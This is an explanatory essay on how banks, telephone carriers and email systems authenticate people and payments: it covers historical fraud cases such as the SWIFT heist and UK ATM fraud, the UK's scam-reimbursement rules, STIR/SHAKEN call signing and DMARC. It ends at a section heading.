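In February 2016, thieves sent orders over SWIFT to move money out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account at the New York Fed. Anderson attributes the theft to North Korean agents, who seem to have used malware to steal bank staff's login details. Four orders moved $81 million to the Philippines, where a casino helped launder it, and the victims recovered only $18 million. A fifth order sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, but the paying bank noticed a spelling mistake and stopped the payment. The Fed flagged another 30 orders, worth $851 million, for staff review and did not send them.

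The thieves attacked the Bangladeshi central bank's own gateway to SWIFT, according to Anderson, whose description is more exact than Schenk's statement that they hacked the SWIFT system. The network correctly identified the bank's connection as the source of the orders, just as Security Pacific's check had correctly established that Rifkin knew the code. A message authentication code could not have shown that an order was suspicious. People at other banks looked at what the orders said, which is largely why the thieves got away with only $63 million of the $952 million they tried to take.

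Malware also weakens the rule that two people must approve a payment, which assumes that a thief has to corrupt both of them. Anderson points out that taking over two clerks' computers is easier than bribing two clerks, and not much harder than taking over one if the firm sets up all its machines alike. Thieves have used this method against medium-sized companies, often making many payments of a few thousand each because banks watch large ones more closely. An American company that doesn't notice a false payment by the next day usually can't get the money back, so who bears the loss depends on the daily check of the accounts.

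That check does not catch every false order. A bank can use SWIFT to guarantee another bank's loan. Giving the guarantee moves no money, so the accounts still balance if it is false. The fraud comes out only when the borrower has disappeared and the lender asks the guarantor to pay.

About 11,000 banks own SWIFT, according to the University of Edinburgh slides, and it carries instructions for some $125 trillion a year. Schenk calls it the dominant messaging system for payments between banks in different countries. Central banks oversee it mainly by persuasion. They considered supervising it in the 1970s but decided to take part only as members, partly because it carried instructions and did not settle payments.

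Four years after the theft, the blog Financial Cryptography (2020) argued that SWIFT's and its banks' checks protect messages on the network but "don't cover rogue injection", meaning false orders entered at a member bank. It proposed that each person or system handling an order sign it with a separate key, to show that they had authorised the payment and not merely passed it on. This would make it harder to insert a false order partway through the process. But a thief who controls a clerk's computer may also be able to use the clerk's signing key, unless the clerk keeps the key on another device and reads the order there before signing.

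## How did banks recognise customers at a distance, and who paid when they failed?

Test keys and SWIFT let banks recognise each other, but a bank could not give every customer a table of secret numbers to lock in a safe. It needed secrets that customers already knew. In 1850 a savings bank in New York used details from its depositors' family histories.

### The test books

The Emigrant Savings Bank, which grew out of a society that helped Irish immigrants, opened on 30 September 1850. Its first depositor was Bridget White of Henry Street, a tailor's wife. According to New York Irish History's *Historical Treasures from the Vaults of Emigrant Savings Bank* (1995), the bank recorded that she came from Ferrymount in Queen's County, had reached New York in July 1841 on the *Fairfield* from Liverpool, and was the daughter of John Flanagan and Bridget Fahy. It also named her four brothers and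 three sisters.

The bank called the ledgers that held these details test books. If a depositor lost her passbook, a clerk asked her questions from the test book. If she answered correctly, she got a new passbook and access to her money. Salvato (1997) explains in *A User's Guide to the Emigrant Savings Bank Records* that the test was especially useful for depositors who could not read or write. They had no signature to compare, but they already knew their mother's maiden name. A thief with someone else's passbook was unlikely to know which ship the owner had sailed on.

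The main risk came from people close to the depositor. When Michael Sullivan opened an account in October 1856, the clerk recorded his birthplace, his ship, his parents, his brothers Cornelius and David and his sister Ellen. Any of these siblings could have answered most questions about him. They were in Ireland at the time, but they might not have stayed there. *Using the Records of the Emigrant Savings Bank*, from the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society, describes how Irish immigrants often sent money home to bring the next relative over. A brother who followed Michael to New York would still have had to pass for him in front of a clerk.

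### Private but not secret

A maiden name is a good shared secret only while few people can look it up. Every school, employer, insurer and government office that records it gives thieves another place to find it. The surviving test books are now one of those places. They describe more than 66,000 account holders, and anyone can search them for a fee on the genealogy site Ancestry.

Banks that served customers by telephone had much the same problem as the Emigrant's clerks, because a caller can't sign anything or show a passbook. Banks could ask personal questions, such as the mother's maiden name, which Frank Miller's telegraph code had already used in 1882. But a telephone impostor doesn't have to look or sound much like the customer, and if one bank turns him away he can ring another. A customer whose mother's maiden name has leaked also can't choose a new one.

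NIST dropped security questions from its list of acceptable methods when it revised its digital identity guidelines in 2017. NIST's *Change Log* describes them as a special case of passwords, and often a very weak one. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret", and that people give the same ones to many websites, so a thief who breaks into one site can use them on the others. The answers are also harder to store safely. A well-designed service keeps only a scrambled version of each password, which it cannot read but can check against what the user types. This works only if the user types exactly the same thing each time. Someone who once answered "Central High" may later say "Central High School", so the service often has to keep the answer in readable form.

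The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) forbids services from prompting people to use security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose a password. This rule, in the part titled *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, is for US federal systems. Other organisations may follow it voluntarily, so a bank can still ask for a maiden name.

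Criminals took £29.6 million through British telephone banking in 2016 and £7.9 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The trade body partly credits software that recognises customers' voices for the fall, but fewer people now bank by telephone.

### How a bank made a PIN

Cash machines needed a secret that a computer could check without a clerk's judgement. Some early British machines took punched cards worth £10 each, which the bank returned with the customer's statement. According to the University of Edinburgh lecture, fraud followed once people had worked out the PIN code, and Lloyds Bank asked IBM for stronger encryption.

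In the system that became standard, the bank encrypted the customer's account number with a secret key, took the first four characters of the result, and replaced any letters with digits to get the PIN. In the lecture's example, the account number 5641 8203 3428 2218 produced 22BD, which became 2213 when B was replaced with 1 and D with 3. If the customer preferred another PIN, such as 1979, the bank stored the difference between the two numbers, called the offset. Here the offset was 9766, because adding it to 2213 one digit at a time, without carrying, gives 1979.

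Only the customer was supposed to know the PIN. Banks therefore did PIN calculations inside tamper-resistant computers, called hardware security modules, which kept the keys and PINs from bank staff. In 1989 one bank accidentally broke this protection. It wanted to change customers' account numbers without changing their PINs, so it had the manufacturers add a command that calculated the offset each customer would need with the new number.

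A dishonest employee could use that command to find anyone's PIN. Suppose his own account number produces the PIN 4321 and a customer has chosen 1979. He enters the customer's move to his account number, and the machine returns only the new offset, 7658. He adds this to 4321, again without carrying, and gets the customer's PIN, 1979.

The card was easier to attack than the machine because anyone with the right equipment could read and rewrite the account details on its magnetic stripe. Andrew Stone, who had worked with magnetic cards for building access, noticed what seemed to be an encrypted PIN on his bank card. He wrote his wife's account number onto the stripe and found that he could withdraw her money with his own PIN. His bank had not used the account number when it encrypted the PIN, so the machine could not detect that the two belonged to different customers. Arthur (2005), in *How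 ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, reports that Stone claimed to have taken £750,000 in all, partly by watching people type their PINs and collecting discarded receipts, which often showed the full account number.

Banks dealt with forged stripes in the late 1980s by adding a card verification value, a code calculated from the card's details with another secret key. A thief with only a receipt and a PIN could not work out this code. But he could copy the whole stripe, including the code, if he had the card or fitted a cash machine with a skimmer, a hidden device that reads stripes.

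### Phantom withdrawals

By the early 1990s, British customers were complaining about cash machine withdrawals they had not made. In 1992 the Consumers' Association brought the problem to Alistair Kelman, a barrister who specialised in computer law, and he assembled a group action for more than 2,000 people. Kelman argued that a bank could take money from an account only with the customer's mandate, or instruction to pay, so it had to refund any withdrawal the customer had not made or permitted, just as it had to bear the loss on a cheque with a forged signature.

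The cheque rule was hard to apply to a PIN. A court can compare a forged signature with the real one, but a PIN looks the same whoever types it. The banks argued that their systems could not go wrong, so the customer must have typed the PIN or let somebody else learn it. Kelman met a woman whose card paid out cash but never charged her account. He concluded that she had received a card for one of the dummy accounts that banks used for testing, which could pay out real money.

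In April 1993 the banks changed their rules so that a customer would pay at most the first £50 of a disputed withdrawal, and possibly nothing. Arthur reports that the next month their lawyers admitted in court, one by one, that the systems were not infallible.

Kelman also said he had learned that computer staff at one bank had rigged its system to issue only three different PINs. Since a cash machine allowed three attempts, they could forge a card for any account and be sure of guessing its PIN. Arthur took this from documents that Kelman had filed in a claim for unpaid fees, and Kelman had an interest in making his work sound important. The £50 limit is better established, and it shows how far the banks had moved from blaming the customer for everything.

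### A new code for each payment

Britain began introducing chip and PIN cards in 2004. A magnetic stripe gives the same data to every machine that reads it, so a copy works as well as the original. With a chip card, the terminal sends the card the amount, the date and a number that is supposed to be random. The chip combines these with a secret key it stores to calculate a new code for each payment, and the bank checks the code. A thief who records a code can't use it for a different amount or on another day, and the random number should stop him from reusing it on the same day.

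The protection then depends on the machine's number being unpredictable. After disputed withdrawals in Majorca, researchers found that part of each number from one cash machine was fixed and the rest came from a counter that repeated every three minutes. When they tested other machines, about half used counters. A criminal who can predict the number needs the card only briefly. He has it calculate codes for future payments, then uses them after the customer has taken the card back.

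The University of Edinburgh lecture illustrates this with a British sailor who paid €33 for two drinks in a Barcelona bar. He later found that ten payments of €3,300 had left his account, an hour apart, from the same terminal but through three different banks. Lloyds told him his card and PIN had been used. A chip card has no screen, so the customer has to trust the shop's terminal to show the amount the card is approving.

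### Where the fraud went

The lecture puts total losses at £504.7 million in 2004 and £844.9 million in 2018, which makes chip and PIN look like a failure. The 2018 total equals the sum of UK Finance's figures for cards, remote banking (by internet, telephone and mobile app) and cheques. The 2004 total may cover fewer kinds of fraud, so part of the increase may come from counting more. On the 2018 basis, losses have since fallen:

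| Losses | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | £671.4m | £594.9m |
| Remote banking | £152.9m | £104.4m |
| Cheques | £20.6m | £4.1m |
| **Total** | **£844.9m** | **£703.4m** |

People also spend far more by card than they used to. Card fraud as a share of card turnover fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, according to UK Finance. That period began long after the rollout, so we can infer little from it about the rollout's immediate effect.

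Total losses fell to £439.5 million in 2005, rose to £676.8 million by 2008, and fell again to £452.7 million in 2011. Fraud on payments made without the card present, such as telephone and internet orders, rose as soon as chip cards arrived. The chip does not protect these payments because the buyer gives only the details printed on the card. This movement of fraud from a protected channel to a less protected one is called displacement.

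Counterfeiting grew at first, though chips should have stopped it. Customers were now typing their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines, which gave thieves many more places to steal them. Cards still had stripes for machines that could not read chips, especially abroad, so a thief could copy the stripe in Britain and withdraw money overseas. This became harder as more countries adopted chips. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025.

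Purchases without the card present now account for 71 per cent of card losses. Banks have tried to protect them by sending one-time passcodes to customers' phones, but criminals persuade customers to read the codes out. UK Finance credits these checks with reducing the average loss from this kind of fraud, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million over the same period, so total losses hardly changed.

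### Who was careless?

Chip and PIN also changed who paid for disputed transactions. According to the University of Edinburgh lecture, the cardholder was liable if someone had used the PIN, and the shop was liable otherwise. The banks reasoned that if the right card and PIN had been used, the customer must have been negligent or complicit.

This argument has some merit. A bank can't stop a customer from writing a PIN on the card or lending both to a relative, and one that refunded every disputed payment would attract some dishonest claims. Temoshok and colleagues accept that technical controls can rarely detect when people willingly share their secrets, and they make users responsible for protecting those secrets.

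But the argument works only if a thief had no other way to learn the PIN, and he had several. He could watch the customer type it, hide a camera above the keypad, tamper with a shop's terminal or bribe someone at the bank. The customer could not inspect the equipment, and the bank held the records that might show what had happened. Rogers's case for making the provider bear such losses is therefore stronger for PINs than for cheques.

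Even when banks as a group bear the losses, they do not always fix the equipment. The lecture gives the example of a bank that supplies a million terminals to shops. Spending an extra £10 on each to make it secure, or £10 million in all, would prevent £100 million of fraud. But if the bank had issued only 8 per cent of the cards in use, it would save about £8 million, less than it spent, while its competitors saved the other £92 million. A similar problem with incentives may explain why criminals found it easy to tap terminals that had passed an official security evaluation. The oil company Shell had to replace all its terminals.

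American law sets fixed limits on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised spending. For a credit card, the limit is $50. For a debit card, it is $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and $500 after that. A customer who leaves fraudulent payments on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. These rising limits give customers a reason to report a theft quickly. If a customer disputes a debit payment, the bank must prove that the customer authorised it, so the customer does not have to prove that a machine made a mistake.

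British banks now refund almost all victims of card fraud, according to UK Finance. That claim covers cases the banks have confirmed as fraud, so it may leave out a customer whose bank still insists that he made the payment himself.

### Checking the payee's name

None of these rules helped customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves. The British call this authorised push payment fraud. For example, a thief posing as a house buyer's solicitor sends her new account details for the deposit, and she transfers the money to him. The bank has authenticated her correctly and she has authorised the payment, so neither a PIN nor a chip would prevent the fraud.

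The customer is mistaken about who owns the receiving account, and her bank can check that. With Britain's Confirmation of Payee service, she types the payee's name along with the account details. Before the money moves, the service compares that name with the one on the receiving account and shows her whether they match. If the thief's account is in his own name, she sees a warning.

The check can't help when the name is right but the payee is dishonest. Someone who believes in a fake investment will pay the company selling it, and the company's name will match its account. UK Finance therefore separates scams that divert a payment from those in which victims pay the person they meant to pay. Diverted payments fell from over half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million.

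This is what one would expect if name checks worked and criminals moved to scams that get past them. It doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because banks were also improving their warnings and payment monitoring during those years. The main independent evaluation of Britain's measures against these scams did not measure the effect of name checks separately.

### Making banks repay

That evaluation concerned a rule by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) that, from October 2024, required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims. Until then, reimbursement depended on a voluntary code. In 2023 firms that had signed the code repaid 68 per cent of what their customers lost to these scams, while the others, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17 per cent.

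The victim's bank must now normally repay up to £85,000 within five business days, though it can deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. The victim's bank can refuse to repay if the customer was not cautious enough, for instance if they ignored a relevant warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

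Splitting the cost was the larger change for many firms. A thief needs an account to receive the money, and often uses one belonging to a mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their account. Before the change, the firm that held the mule's account generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for mules.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, used data from firms that handle 95 per cent of Britain's near-instant bank transfers. It estimated that scam losses on these transfers were 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent, and some did not reduce it.

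Frontier Economics took this pattern as evidence that the rule worked, since the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next anyway, and those with the weakest controls could improve most easily. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm that had not signed the old code said its potential losses had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. The firm built new detection models, began holding risky payments and made its name-check messages clearer. Another interviewee thought the whole industry was more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

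UK Finance's figures show that losses to these scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million, which seems to contradict the evaluation. However, UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. The difference is greatest for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. Without investment scams, the two sets of data broadly agree. But investment scams made up 38 per cent of losses in 2025, so the evaluation cannot yet show whether the rule has reduced the most expensive kind of scam.

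Banks had warned that people who expected a refund would stop being careful. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5 per cent because the customer had invented the scam. But some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove, and found the standard of caution hard to apply. This is also an early test of the banks' argument, since only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, and it is unlikely to have made the others less careful.

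Some of the fraud seems to have moved again. Losses on scam payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew quickly, but that growth began before the rule. Frontier Economics put the extra cost to firms at £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in foreign scams and also reduced the scams that victims had not yet reported, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoided and any growth in scams that might have occurred without the rule.

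Victims are better off since the change, with firms repaying 65 per cent of losses, up from 54 per cent. The regulator's own figure is higher because it excludes claims the rule does not cover. PSR (2026) reports that firms repaid 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Customers' chances of being repaid still depend on where they bank. Rates at individual firms range from 21 to 94 per cent, although some of that spread comes from differences in how firms record claims.

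Banks now complain more about other companies than about careless customers. UK Finance points out that 66 per cent of these scams begin online and 17 per cent by telephone or text message, yet banks are the only businesses that must repay victims. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. Customers once used the same principle against the banks, that a company should answer for the part of the system it controls. A social media company can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, whereas a bank sees only a customer who is determined to pay. But a bank can still delay the payment or close the mule's account, so the principle supports sharing the loss more widely, not releasing the banks from it. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) set December 2026 as the date for a formal consultation on the reimbursement rules.

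## Why were caller ID and email sender addresses left open to forgery for so long?

British banks complain that scams reach their customers through other companies' networks. The victim's main clue to the sender's identity is often the phone number or email address on the screen, and for decades a swindler could put almost anything there. Thousands of independent companies run the telephone and email networks, and none could fix the problem alone, whereas SWIFT, a members-only network, could make every bank use the same authentication codes. A telephone company that checked its own callers mainly protected other companies' customers.

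### How the displayed number lost its meaning

When telephone companies first sold caller ID, the number normally came from their own equipment, which had to identify the calling line for billing. Households could not change it. Firms with their own switchboards could send a different number, such as their main office line, and telephone companies passed these numbers to each other without checking them. People learned to trust the display because few swindlers had the equipment to falsify it.

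With internet calling, the caller's software can supply the number the recipient sees, so showing a false one, known as spoofing, takes little more effort than typing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes swindlers showing a number from the victim's own area, or one belonging to a company or government agency the victim would recognise. Many use robocalls, which are automatically dialled calls with a recorded or artificial voice. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, although some were legal, such as appointment reminders.

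Telephone companies could not block every call that showed a different number from the line it came from without blocking legitimate calls too. A doctor who rings a patient from her own phone may want to show the surgery's number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its number. The companies needed to block only callers who had no right to use the number they showed, but a company in the middle of the route had no way to know who had that right.

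Congress first tried to stop caller ID forgery by punishing it. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010, banned misleading caller ID information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, can fine offenders but has to ask the Justice Department to collect the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. The British Post Office had also relied on prosecution to protect its postal orders, but its detectives could look for thieves among its own staff, whereas many illegal robocalls come from abroad.

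### How a carrier signs a call

The TRACED Act of December 2019 required telephone carriers to authenticate the numbers their callers displayed. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020) set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for the parts of their networks that used internet technology. Smaller carriers got one or two more years. The method, called STIR/SHAKEN after two sets of technical standards, adds a digital signature to each call.

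Suppose a dentist's receptionist calls a patient. The receptionist's carrier checks what it knows about her and her right to use the number. It writes a short record containing the number and a grade for how much it knows, signs the record with its private key, and attaches it to the electronic message that sets up the call. The patient's carrier looks up the matching public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the patient's carrier knows which company signed the record and that nobody has changed the number since. It can connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

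The signature on this record makes changes detectable but doesn't hide the contents. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) explains this more exactly than the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which calls the record encrypted.

The patient's carrier also needs to know that the key belongs to a real telephone company. An industry body sets the rules for joining the system, and an administrator checks each carrier and gives it a token. The carrier presents the token to one of 11 approved companies, which issues a digital certificate for the carrier's key. The certificates expire, so carriers have to renew them.

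The grade, called an attestation, has three levels:

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It is only passing on a call, for example from abroad, or knows too little for an A or B |

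An A does not show that the caller is honest. A swindler who rents a number in the normal way has a right to use it, so his carrier can correctly give his calls an A. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (October 2025) acknowledged that the system can help people spot a false number but does not identify the caller. The system also can't detect an artificial voice, because the carriers sign and check the call before anyone speaks.

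### The caller pays the carrier that vouches for him

Attestations can also be wrong. The carrier Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that used spoofed numbers and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's statement that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The signatures were genuine, but nobody had done the check that an A-level attestation is supposed to represent. Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million penalty in August 2024.

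The technical standard made this easy because it let each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number. Carriers also have a financial reason not to check closely. A company that verifies callers complained to the FCC that the carriers signing calls "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Some honest carriers can't check, because a business may get its number from one company and make its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number.

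The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Every A was wrong, because an A means the phone company has confirmed the caller's right to use the number. Some of the Bs may have been correct, since a B doesn't include that confirmation.

A call's attestation level still helps a carrier judge whether it is a robocall. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), from a company that sells call-signing software, reports that robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls signed at level A, 3.8 per cent at level B and 7.8 per cent at level C. But carriers sign far more calls at level A than at the other two. TransNexus's figures imply that, of every 10,000 calls, about 54 were robocalls signed at level A, 22 at level B and 62 at level C. A carrier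 that let through every A-level call would therefore let through about two-fifths of the signed robocalls.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules, under which a carrier could give a call an A if it had assigned the number itself, or if the calling company had a certificate from whoever had assigned it. This would replace the customer's word with a credential from someone in a position to know, much as Martelli of the Medici bank relied on a letter from Bueri.

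The industry body, STI-GA, could also take away the credentials of carriers that sign carelessly, but it has mostly done so for other reasons. STI-GA (2026) reports that 99 carriers lost their tokens in 2025 for not paying fees and 99 for not supplying the data used to set those fees. Only seven lost them after the FCC removed them from its register of carriers with plans to stop robocalls. That number is low partly because few of the carriers the FCC removed had tokens. The FCC believes that no company has ever lost its approval to issue certificates, although its staff had heard that some issued a disproportionate number to carriers that gave improper attestations.

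### Signatures lost on the way

A signature is useful only if it reaches the patient's carrier. The receptionist's carrier may hand the call to another company, often the cheapest available, which may pass it to a third. As Adei and colleagues explain, each company usually ends the incoming call session and starts a new one to apply its own routing and billing, and this often drops the signature. Older telephone equipment cannot carry the signature, so a single such link anywhere along the route will lose it, even if the carriers at both ends have modern networks.

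Large carriers often connect directly to each other, so they lose fewer signatures. In the first half of 2025, 84 per cent of calls between the biggest American carriers were signed, compared with 21 per cent of calls involving smaller ones, according to TNS (2025), a company that analyses call traffic. Swindlers exploited this by sending calls through smaller carriers with older equipment.

The law excused older networks from signing calls until a suitable method was available. Their owners had to either replace their equipment or work on such a method, and the FCC did not let carriers charge consumers and small businesses separately for authentication. Like the bank that supplied a million card terminals, a small carrier therefore had little reason to pay for an upgrade. Carriers that had paid to sign their calls sometimes found that another company had dropped the signature and a third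 had labelled the call as spam. In April 2025 the FCC asked in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) whether to require a method for older networks too.

In one method, available since July 2021, a carrier saves a call's signed record in a database before the call enters old equipment, and a carrier further along the route retrieves it. This works technically, but it puts readable records of who is calling whom into databases across the country. Adei and colleagues designed an alternative called Sidecar, which lets only the carriers on a call's route read its record and adds a fraction of a second to the time the call takes to connect.

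Another proposal, *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), avoids signatures by sending a challenge to check whether the caller controls the displayed number. The check therefore does not depend on a carrier's judgment of its customer. This is second-channel confirmation, like the Post Office's telegram to the office named on a money order.

American rules can't make foreign carriers sign calls honestly. A US carrier can normally give a call from abroad only a C, because it doesn't know the caller. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted international calls, cites foreign calls and older circuits to explain why signing did not reduce robocalls, and adds that robocallers have adapted to both gaps. Canada, which required signing from 30 November 2021, has the same problem with calls from abroad.

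### Did the calls stop?

Robocalls reached 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after the main American deadline for signing calls, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing*. The April 2026 total was about a quarter lower. The drop is weak evidence that signing worked, because robocalls vary a lot from month to month and both totals include legal ones. The Congressional Research Service says that signing is credited with an 11 per cent fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to pinpoint.

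Complaint figures are no clearer. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the year before. According to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), robocall complaints were still well below their peak. That peak came in the 2017 fiscal year, long before carriers had to sign calls, so some of the fall may have other causes.

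Some of the fraud may have moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN does not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, though texting might have grown even without this shift.

Signing has at least made illegal calls easier to trace. Investigators used to start with the victim's carrier and ask each company in turn where it got the call. A signature identifies the company that signed the call, even when the displayed number is false. One analysis submitted to the FCC found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it examined, so investigators don't need to watch all 10,872 companies on the FCC's register equally closely.

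### Why email never checked the sender

Email has a similar weakness for a different reason. Engineers designed its basic protocol, SMTP, for a small research network where most users had no reason to impersonate each other. An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use one, like the return address on an envelope, to report a failed delivery. The other appears in the "From" line that the reader sees. SMTP does not require either to be true, so a fraudster can put a bank's address in both.

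This openness was also useful, because a mailing list could pass on a member's message under the member's own name, and a company could hire another firm to send its newsletters. Once millions of servers depended on these practices, nobody could impose a stricter protocol without cutting off honest senders who hadn't adopted it. Engineers instead added three optional checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three use the internet's public directory of domain names, where only the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can publish instructions for it.

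Suppose a builder emails an invoice from accounts@elmbuild.example. With SPF, the builder publishes a list of the servers allowed to send mail for that domain. The customer's mail provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the message came from one of those servers.

DKIM works much like call signing, a comparison Adei and colleagues also make. The builder's server signs the text and some headers with a private key, and the customer's provider checks the signature with the public key published for the domain. If someone changes the invoice's bank account number in transit, the signature no longer matches.

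Neither check protects the "From" line by itself. A thief can register a domain of his own, publish an SPF list and a DKIM key for it, and send a message that passes both checks for his domain while showing accounts@elmbuild.example to the reader. DMARC closes this gap by requiring at least one of the passing domains to match the one in the "From" line. The builder also publishes what providers should do with messages that fail: deliver them anyway, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. The results for several kinds of message would be:

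| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder's invoice | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same invoice, forwarded unchanged by another server | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A forgery showing the builder's address, sent from the thief's domain | Pass, for the thief's domain | Pass, for the thief's domain | Fail |
| A message from elm-build.example, which the thief owns | Pass | Pass | Pass |
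| A message from the builder's own account, sent with a stolen password | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The fourth message passes because the thief owns the domain with the extra hyphen. The checks authenticate a domain, but the customer has to notice that it is the wrong one. Many email programs make this harder by showing the sender's name more prominently than the address.

The fifth is the same fraud the dishonest clerk committed, but carried out by an outsider. A thief with access to the builder's email account can read the real invoices, wait until a large payment is due, and reply in the same conversation with new bank details. The customer can detect the fraud by phoning the builder, as long as she uses a number she already had and not the one in the email.

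In business email compromise, criminals use forged addresses, lookalike domains and stolen accounts to pose as suppliers or managers and get companies to send them money. In 2025, victims reported losing $3 billion to it, second only to investment fraud among the crimes recorded by IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints. Most of the money went by wire transfer, CyberScoop reports. The total does not separate forged addresses from other methods, so it can't be used to judge how well DMARC works, but the fraud remains very profitable even though DMARC is available.

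The FBI attributed just over $30 million of these losses, about 1 per cent, to AI-written emails and cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau warned its AI figures may be too low. A company that has lost money to a well-written email can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Getting thousands of operators to act

Email authentication was easier to adopt gradually than call signing. A DKIM signature travels inside the message, so it normally gets through even if the servers along the way don't support DKIM. The sender and the recipient's email provider can therefore benefit before anyone else adopts it. For a call signature to work, every carrier on the route has to cooperate.

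Even so, domain owners had reasons to put off strict email checks while adoption was voluntary. The builder might have forgotten that an outside firm sends his payment reminders. If he told providers to reject every message that failed DMARC, they might reject those reminders too. Telling providers to deliver failed messages anyway avoided that risk but left his customers exposed to forgeries.

In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three checks for reliable delivery to Gmail and Yahoo addresses. This gave both foreign and American senders a commercial reason to act without any new law. But the two companies accepted a DMARC policy of delivering messages that failed the checks, so a sender could comply without asking receivers to reject forgeries. The rule was also poorly suited to stopping business email compromise, because a thief may need to send only one convincing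 message.

Large telephone carriers had less freedom than mail providers to refuse traffic from companies that did not sign it. A mail provider can put a doubtful message in a spam folder, where the reader may still find it, but a carrier that blocks a doubtful call might be blocking one from a hospital. In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections, which would make the mail providers' approach a legal requirement for carriers.

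Legal orders have clearly increased the number of carriers that sign calls. Just over 100 carriers joined the signing system in 2024. The FCC then ordered carriers that are required to sign calls to use their own certificates instead of another company's, with a compliance date of 18 September 2025 (FCC, 2025). More than 550 joined in 2025, most of them between June and the end of September, according to STI-GA.

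More calls have also been arriving with signatures. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) found only 38.4 per cent of calls arrived signed that month, after a steady decline since the previous October. A year later the figure was 54.8 per cent, the highest the company had recorded. The timing suggests the order helped, although the FCC also removed more than 1,300 carriers from its register in August 2025, and some carriers were replacing old equipment anyway.

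The FCC has also tried to make carriers responsible for the calls they accept from each other, because a carrier ordered to sign calls may still not check its customers carefully. Each carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies it accepts calls from are not sending large amounts of illegal traffic. Under the 2026 proposal, it would have to take effective measures against any illegal calls from those companies, not just large amounts. Like Britain's rule on splitting refunds between banks, this gives companies a reason to drop bad customers.

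Regulators can also cut a carrier off. On 13 November 2026 the FCC gave American networks two days to stop accepting calls from eight companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). A banned company can try to return under a new name, so the May proposal would also make carriers ask new business partners who owns them, what names they have used in the past three years, and whether another carrier has refused them.

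## What now stands in for a familiar voice, face or document?

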